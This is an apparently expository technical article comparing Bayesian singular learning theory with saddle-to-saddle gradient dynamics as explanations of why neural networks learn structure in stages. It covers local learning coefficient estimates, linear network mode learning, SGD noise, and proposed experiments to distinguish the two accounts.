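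Another problem is that the gridworld LLC estimate describes a fairly wide region around the trained agent, not just small changes to an optimal policy. The estimate is 1,000 times the average rise in regret during sampling, so a value of 328.7 means that the sampled policies had on average about 0.33 more regret than the trained agent. The agent's behaviour was nearly optimal, but the sampled policies were almost as bad as phase 2, whose regret is 0.37.

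This also creates an arithmetic link between regret and the LLC. If sampling always led to policies with the same regret, any drop in the trained agent's regret would raise the LLC estimate by 1,000 times the size of the drop, regardless of the learning coefficients. The two transitions would then raise the estimate by 139 and 374. The measured increases were 98 and 203, so this effect can't fully explain the pattern, but it could explain part of it.

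LLC estimates also depend on the choice of sampler. Hitchcock and Hoogland compared two samplers on a single attention head of a transformer. The standard sampler can give plausible but inaccurate LLC curves when its step size is unsuitable. A version that adjusts the step size for each parameter gave more consistent curves and failed visibly when the steps were too large. Using the same sampler settings throughout a training run makes the estimates easier to compare, but settings that suit the end of training can fail earlier, when the loss landscape has a different shape.

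Even perfect estimates would not distinguish the Bayesian explanation from the one based on saddle points, because both predict opposing staircases. The stages in which the LLC falls could be more informative, but neither theory in its usual form explains them.

### Larger models and deliberate interventions

*Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) estimated the LLC during the training of the Pythia language models, a public series with saved checkpoints. The estimates were in the hundreds for models with millions to billions of parameters, whereas a regular model with a billion parameters would have an LLC of 500 million. Estimates this low could mean that the models are extremely degenerate or that the sampler can't resolve most directions. The paper found that the estimates depend on the inverse temperature, so it used the same settings throughout each training run.

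By November 2026, researchers had applied the LLC and related methods to Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and to a reward model with 9 billion, according to *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*. The paper notes that these studies had no independently identified mechanism to compare with the LLC, had no standard for how far the sampler should move, and had not separated the LLC from the Fisher information, a standard measure of how much each parameter matters. The studies extend the measurements to larger networks but do not show that the networks' transitions match transitions in the posterior.

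A survey of interpretability research, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), points out that most of the LLC evidence is retrospective, meaning that researchers find a change in the curve after training and match it to a known event. According to the survey, nobody has yet used the LLC to predict a transition before it happened.

Lee and colleagues tested the prediction that the influence of one training example on another peaks at a phase transition and can change sign. The peak is expected because, when the posterior is divided between two phases, the losses that differ between the phases are strongly correlated. They found both effects in a two-layer linear network that learned to classify living things. Examples of dogs helped the network learn about sparrows while it was separating animals from plants, but hindered this learning while it was separating mammals from birds. Removing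 examples only during the period of peak influence had a larger effect than removing them at other times.

These results show that influence changes during training, but they are weak evidence for coexisting phases. Lee and colleagues also derived the changes in influence directly from the linear network's learning equations, without assuming a posterior divided between two phases.

Wang and Murfet went further by changing the training data of a language model with 3 million parameters. They sampled around a trained network to find which tokens most affected its induction circuit. Giving one group of these tokens more weight in training made the circuit form earlier, and giving that group less weight delayed the circuit or prevented it from forming. The local posterior therefore contains information that can help control training. The experiment is a weaker test of the Bayesian account, because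 extra weight on text that rewards induction would probably speed up the circuit's formation under other theories too.

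## Why gradient descent learns simple structure first: the account from saddle points

The main alternative explanation of staged learning uses only the loss and the path gradient descent takes across it, without a posterior. At a saddle point, the gradient is zero but the loss still falls in some directions. A multi-layer network initialized with very small weights starts near a saddle, because the gradient is zero when every weight is zero. Training stays near that saddle until one piece of structure has grown large enough to affect the loss noticeably. It then moves quickly towards another saddle, where the network has that structure but lacks the next piece. Researchers call this saddle-to-saddle dynamics. Each step lowers the loss and adds structure, as a typical Bayesian phase transition does.

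### Two weights in sequence

The smallest example is the network with output v·w·x. If the true slope is s and x² averages 1, the loss is ½(s − vw)² up to a constant. *On the loss landscape of the linear neural network* (2026) describes this landscape for s = 1. The origin is a saddle, and the only other critical points are the perfect solutions on the curve vw = 1. Gradient descent with very small steps, called gradient flow, follows hyperbolas from near the origin to that curve. Its equations are

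τ dv/dt = w(s − vw) and τ dw/dt = v(s − vw),

where τ sets the unit of time. Both v² and w² change at the rate 2vw(s − vw)/τ, so their difference stays constant, which is why the paths are hyperbolas. Weights that start equal therefore stay equal. For the learned slope a = vw, the product rule gives τ da/dt = (v² + w²)(s − a), and with equal weights this becomes

τ da/dt = 2a(s − a).

While a is small, it grows exponentially at the rate 2s/τ. Once it approaches s, growth stops. The full solution is an S-shaped curve,

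a(t) = s / [1 + (s/a_0 − 1) exp(−2st/τ)],

which reaches half of s at t = (τ/2s) log(s/a_0 − 1). Since a_0 is the square of the starting weight w_0, this delay is about (τ/s) log(√s/w_0). The rise from 10% to 90% of s takes about 2.2τ/s from any small starting value. Smaller starting weights lengthen the plateau but leave the drop as fast as before.

### Many modes, learned in order of strength

Saxe, McClelland and Ganguli showed in 2013 that the same equation governs larger two-layer linear networks, and Levine sets out their solution. A singular value decomposition splits the correlation between inputs and outputs into modes, each linking one input pattern to one output pattern with a strength s. If the inputs are uncorrelated with unit variance, and the starting weights are balanced between the layers and aligned with the modes, the network learns each mode independently along an S-shaped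 curve. It learns stronger modes earlier, and the loss falls in steps when the learning times are far enough apart.

Each mode is stationary at 0 and at s, so every combination of learned and missing modes gives a stationary point. Three modes give eight such points. Training from equal small values passes near only four of them: those with no modes learned, only the strongest, the strongest two, and all three.

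*Gradient Flow Equations for Deep Linear Neural Networks* (Wendin and Altafini, 2025) surveys the mathematics of these landscapes. With squared loss, every local minimum of a deep linear network is global, and every other critical point is a saddle. A plateau therefore slows training, but training doesn't need noise or luck to get past it. The paper also reports that networks that start far from the origin learn all the modes at once, so the staircase depends on where training begins as well as on the shape of the loss.

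### The same modes under the posterior

The Bayesian account also puts strong modes first. At unit noise, leaving out a mode of strength s raises the loss by s²/2. With equal constant terms, the posterior should acquire the mode when

n / log n = 2Δλ/s².

For two weights in sequence, Δλ is zero, because λ = 1/2 both for the cross of solutions at zero slope and for the curve of solutions at a non-zero slope. For a network with one input, one hidden unit and seven outputs, Δλ is 3. If the true map is zero, setting the hidden unit's incoming weight w to zero is enough to match it, so λ = 1/2. If the true map is non-zero, all seven products of w with an outgoing weight must be right. The only freedom left among the eight weights is to multiply w by a factor and divide the outgoing weights by it, so λ = 7/2. The growth equation is still the same as for two weights, provided the weights start balanced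 and aligned.

| Strength s | Time to half strength, a_0 = 10⁻⁴ | Time to half strength, a_0 = 10⁻⁸ | n_cr from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 10.4τ | 21.9τ | 198 |
| 0.2 | 19.0τ | 42.0τ | 1,042 |
| 0.1 | 34.5τ | 80.6τ | 5,125 |

Halving a mode's strength roughly doubles the training time but multiplies the critical sample size by about five. A strong mode comes first in training because it grows at a faster exponential rate. It comes first in the posterior because each sample gives more evidence for it, so fewer samples are needed to outweigh the loss of volume.

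The constants are not really equal, however, and in this network the posterior can be worked out exactly. With a standard normal prior and the true loss in place of the sample loss, integrating over the seven outgoing weights leaves a density for w proportional to

exp(−w²/2) (1 + nw²)^(−7/2) exp(−ns² / (2 + 2nw²)).

This density has a single peak at w = 0 until n reaches about 7/s². The peak then splits in two, and the halves move apart continuously. At these peaks, the average learned strength reaches half of s at n ≈ 14/s², which is 88, 350 and 1,400 samples for the three modes in the table. The formula gives sample sizes that are two to four times too high because weak modes have more prior mass near them. The constant term for a mode of strength s contains 2Δλ log s, which turns Δλ log n into Δλ log(ns²). The required sample size therefore still scales as 1/s², but without the extra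 factor of log n.

The posterior also changes continuously here, in a second-order transition. The zero map is at a saddle point rather than a local minimum, so no barrier separates it from the solution. By contrast, the singular model selection principle in its usual form compares separate minima.

### Deeper and nonlinear networks

With three weights in sequence, every second derivative of the loss is zero at the origin. The surface there is flatter than at an ordinary saddle, so training takes much longer to leave. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, calculate how much longer when the first r layers start with weights of size ε and the remaining layers start with weights of ordinary size.

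A simplified chain of single weights shows the mechanism. The gradient for one small weight contains the product of the other r − 1 small weights, so if all of them equal w,

dw/dt ≈ κΓ w^(r−1).

Here κ is the product of the ordinary-sized weights, and Γ is the length of the vector E[yx], the correlation between the target and the inputs. Integrating from ε to a fixed small threshold gives the escape time, up to a constant factor:

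| Small layers | Escape time | Effect of making ε ten times smaller |
|---|---|---|
| r = 1 | 1/Γ | Almost none |
| r = 2 | log(1/ε)/Γ | Adds a fixed amount |
| r = 3 | 1/(εΓ) | Ten times longer |
| r = 4 | 1/(ε²Γ) | A hundred times longer |

Rawal and DeWeese prove that the same law holds for nonlinear networks with smooth activation functions that are zero at zero and have a positive slope there, such as tanh. The width, total depth and activation function change only the constant factor. To test the law, they fitted this factor at one starting scale and predicted the escape times at other scales. The predictions closely matched the escape times in training on images of handwritten digits (MNIST) and small colour photographs (CIFAR-10), and they remained accurate under SGD.

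The theorem covers only the first escape, and only targets that correlate with the inputs. If the network has a single output, a target made of several features produces one joint departure from the saddle, along a fixed weighted sum of those features, so the number of plateaus needn't equal the number of features. In Nguyen and Barbier's Bayesian theory, too, the learner first recovers such a weighted sum and only later the separate features.

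This theorem doesn't apply to ReLU, because ReLU has a kink at zero. *Saddle-To-Saddle Dynamics in Deep ReLU Networks* (2025) addresses that case, and notes that earlier theory for deep nonlinear networks relied on the network behaving almost linearly near the origin. It also discusses how neurons can gather into groups that each act as a single neuron. Such redundancy tends to lower the learning coefficient, so gradient descent from small weights may pass through solutions that are simple in the Bayesian sense without comparing volumes.

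For two-layer networks, Kunin and colleagues developed a more detailed description in 2025, called alternating gradient flows. As Rawal and DeWeese summarise it, training alternates between a slow period, when inactive units turn towards a useful direction, and a fast one, when their weights grow. This description predicts the order, timing and size of successive steps.

The delay can also depend on how the parts of a target build on each other. Levine cites a 2023 theorem by Abbe, Boix-Adserà and Misiakiewicz about two-layer networks learning a target that depends on only a few of the inputs. Training again goes from saddle to saddle, and leap complexity, which measures how many new inputs the network has to combine at once, determines how long training stays near each saddle.

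Suppose each input is randomly +1 or −1. The target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 has a leap of 1, because a network can find x_1 first and then needs only one new input for each later term. The target x_1x_2x_3 alone has a leap of 3, because it has no correlation with any single input or the product of any two, so the network gets no guidance until it combines all three.

### Whether the noise of SGD matters

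Gradient flow leaves out the noise of SGD. If this noise let training visit solutions in proportion to their volume, SGD would look more Bayesian than gradient flow does. In *Stochastic Gradient Descent in the Saddle-to-Saddle Regime of Deep Linear Networks* (April 2026), Corlouer, Semler and colleagues found that noise changes the speed of learning but not the order in which the network learns the modes.

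Their formula helps to explain why. They model SGD as gradient flow with random kicks whose size depends on the current weights. In a two-layer network without noise in the labels, the variance of the kicks to a mode is proportional to

(η/b) (s − a)² a²,

where η is the learning rate and b the batch size. The factor a² appears because the noise in one layer's gradient is multiplied by the weights of the other layer. Near the saddle the kicks shrink along with the gradient, so they do little to push an unlearned mode into place. The factor (s − a)² removes them again once the network has learned the mode. The noise is largest at half strength in a two-layer network and at 0.6 of full strength in a four-layer one.

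In simulations of linear networks with up to six layers, SGD learned the modes in the same order as gradient descent but typically took longer. The equations predict timing less reliably. In one comparison, actual SGD took about 200 units of time to learn every mode, while a simulation of the equations took about 30.

SGD's final distribution in this model also differs from the ordinary posterior. Each mode settles exactly at its target strength if there is no label noise. Label noise makes it fluctuate around the target with a variance proportional to η/b, whereas the posterior's variance depends on the number of samples.

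The result assumes that every batch is new, that steps are very small, and that the weights stay balanced and aligned with the modes. Corlouer and colleagues found that alignment did not always hold in their own runs. They also cite earlier work showing that noise does lead to sparser solutions in linear networks with diagonal weight matrices. Other work they cite shows that SGD noise in deep linear networks does not allow jumps from lower to higher rank. Since the rank of a linear map is its number of modes, noise could not then drive the usual Bayesian transition towards greater complexity.

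Finite steps add a further correction. *Stochastic learning flow* (Schmid and Murray, 2026) follows the average and spread of the weights over many SGD runs. The average descends the loss plus a term that multiplies the spread by the curvature, and this term can help training leave a saddle. For a two-layer linear network that passes two saddles, the paper's equations predicted the learning curve much better than gradient flow did at large learning rates and small batch sizes. The equations failed where the distribution of weights became strongly non-Gaussian.

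### What complexity means at a saddle

The local learning coefficient, as Cullen and colleagues define it, requires a ball around the chosen point in which no parameter has lower loss. No such ball exists at a saddle, so the definition does not apply at the saddles of deep linear networks. These networks otherwise seem ideal for joining the two accounts, because the training path has an exact solution and algebraic formulas give the learning coefficients.

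For two weights in sequence, the loss near the origin differs from its value there by about −s·v·w. It is lower wherever v and w have the same sign, which is half of any small square around the origin. The volume of parameters with loss below the saddle's value plus ε therefore doesn't shrink to zero as ε does, so the exponent would be 0.

In September 2026, Levine posed the repair as an open problem. The task is to find a suitable measure of complexity at the saddle with k learned modes, calculate it for deep linear networks, and prove or refute that it rises as the loss falls in steps during training. Levine suggests one candidate measure, which counts nearby parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's, above or below. No solution seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

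In two-layer networks, that candidate falls as training lowers the loss, rather than rising as hoped. At the origin of the two-weight network, the condition is roughly |vw| < ε/s, which gives the cross-shaped region from the introduction. The area of this region shrinks like ε log(1/ε), so the exponent is 1. At the solutions, where vw = s, the condition gives a strip of width proportional to √ε, so the exponent is 1/2.

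With more modes, each one the network has not yet learned contributes a term like −s·v·w to the loss near a saddle. This term takes both signs, so a surface of parameters with exactly the saddle's loss passes through the neighbourhood. The parameters whose loss is within ε of the saddle's fill a layer around this surface, and the layer's volume is proportional to ε up to a logarithmic factor. The exponent of ε is therefore 1 at every saddle, however many modes the network has learned.

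We can also treat the target as if it contained only the k learned modes. The saddle then becomes a global minimum of a different loss, and its learning coefficient λ is well defined. In the seven-output network, λ rises from 1/2 to 7/2. For a network with ten inputs, ten hidden units and ten outputs, Aoyagi and Watanabe's 2005 formula gives λ values of 37.5, 40, 42 and 44 for zero, one, two and three learned modes. *Dimension and RLCT for deep linear networks* (2024) gives explicit formulas for deeper networks (the RLCT, or real log canonical threshold, is another name for λ).

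These numbers do rise in steps, although in the two-weight network λ stays at 1/2 and only the multiplicity changes. But they describe the posterior for a different target from the one the network is learning. For the real target, the posterior has no separate phase at the saddle.

Levine proposes, as a first check, running the usual LLC estimator along a simulated staircase. For two weights in sequence, we can predict the estimate when the estimator's penalty, again k/2 times the squared distance, is strong enough that r = nβs/k is less than 1. At the origin, the loss curves upwards along one diagonal and downwards along the other, and their contributions add up to −r²/(1 − r²). At the balanced solution, the estimate is r/(1 + 2r). For r = 1/2, the estimate rises from −0.33 at the origin to 0.25 at the balanced solution.

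So the estimate steps up even though λ, calculated with the pretend target, is 1/2 at both ends. It rises because a downhill direction disappears, and the same effect may inflate the LLC jumps of the polygon autoencoder.

### Observations that would separate the two accounts

Both accounts predict falling loss and rising complexity, so an experiment to tell them apart has to change something that affects only one of them. Label noise is a simple option. With new data at every step and a small learning rate, extra noise leaves the average gradient unchanged, so the saddle account predicts nearly the same delays. For the posterior, quadrupling the noise variance cuts the evidence per sample to a quarter, so each mode should require about four times as many samples.

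Starting weights, by contrast, can make training learn a weaker mode first without affecting the posterior under a fixed prior. In the table, a mode of strength 0.2 that starts at 10⁻⁸ reaches half strength at 42.0τ, later than a mode of strength 0.1 that starts at 10⁻⁴. Rawal and DeWeese's experiments support the saddle account's predictions about starting size, at least for the first plateau.

The starting distribution and the prior have different effects, although a defender of the Bayesian account could argue that they play the same role. In the two-weight network, a normal prior of width ε adds about s/ε² to the free energy of a solution of strength s, and the solution's better fit to the data offsets this only after roughly 2/(sε²) samples. The number of samples needed therefore grows like 1/ε² as ε shrinks, whereas the training delay grows like log(1/ε).

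Training and the posterior can pick up modes in opposite orders when the stronger mode is also more complex. Suppose a network consists of two separate blocks, one with seven outputs and a mode of strength 0.12, and the other with one output and a mode of strength 0.1. From equal starting values of 10⁻⁴, training reaches half strength at 29.5τ in the seven-output block and at 34.5τ in the one-output block. But the posterior's peak leaves zero first in the one-output block, at about 100 samples, compared with about 490 in the seven-output block, because the weaker mode requires fewer weights to be set precisely.

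Leap complexity offers a similar test for nonlinear networks. Training on the target x_1 + x_1x_2 + x_1x_2x_3 relies on the first two terms as intermediate steps toward the third. If they are removed, the saddle account predicts that training will take much longer to learn x_1x_2x_3. Each sample still gives the same evidence for that term, so its critical sample size should change only to the extent that the network needs extra weights to represent it alone.

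Dataset size affects where the posterior concentrates and where gradient descent ends. For the seven-output network with s = 0.1 and 300 samples, the posterior density of w still peaks at zero. But gradient descent on the same samples, run until the loss stops falling, leaves the saddle and fits the sample's slopes exactly. Noise contributes about 0.15 to the size of those slopes, more than the true mode does.
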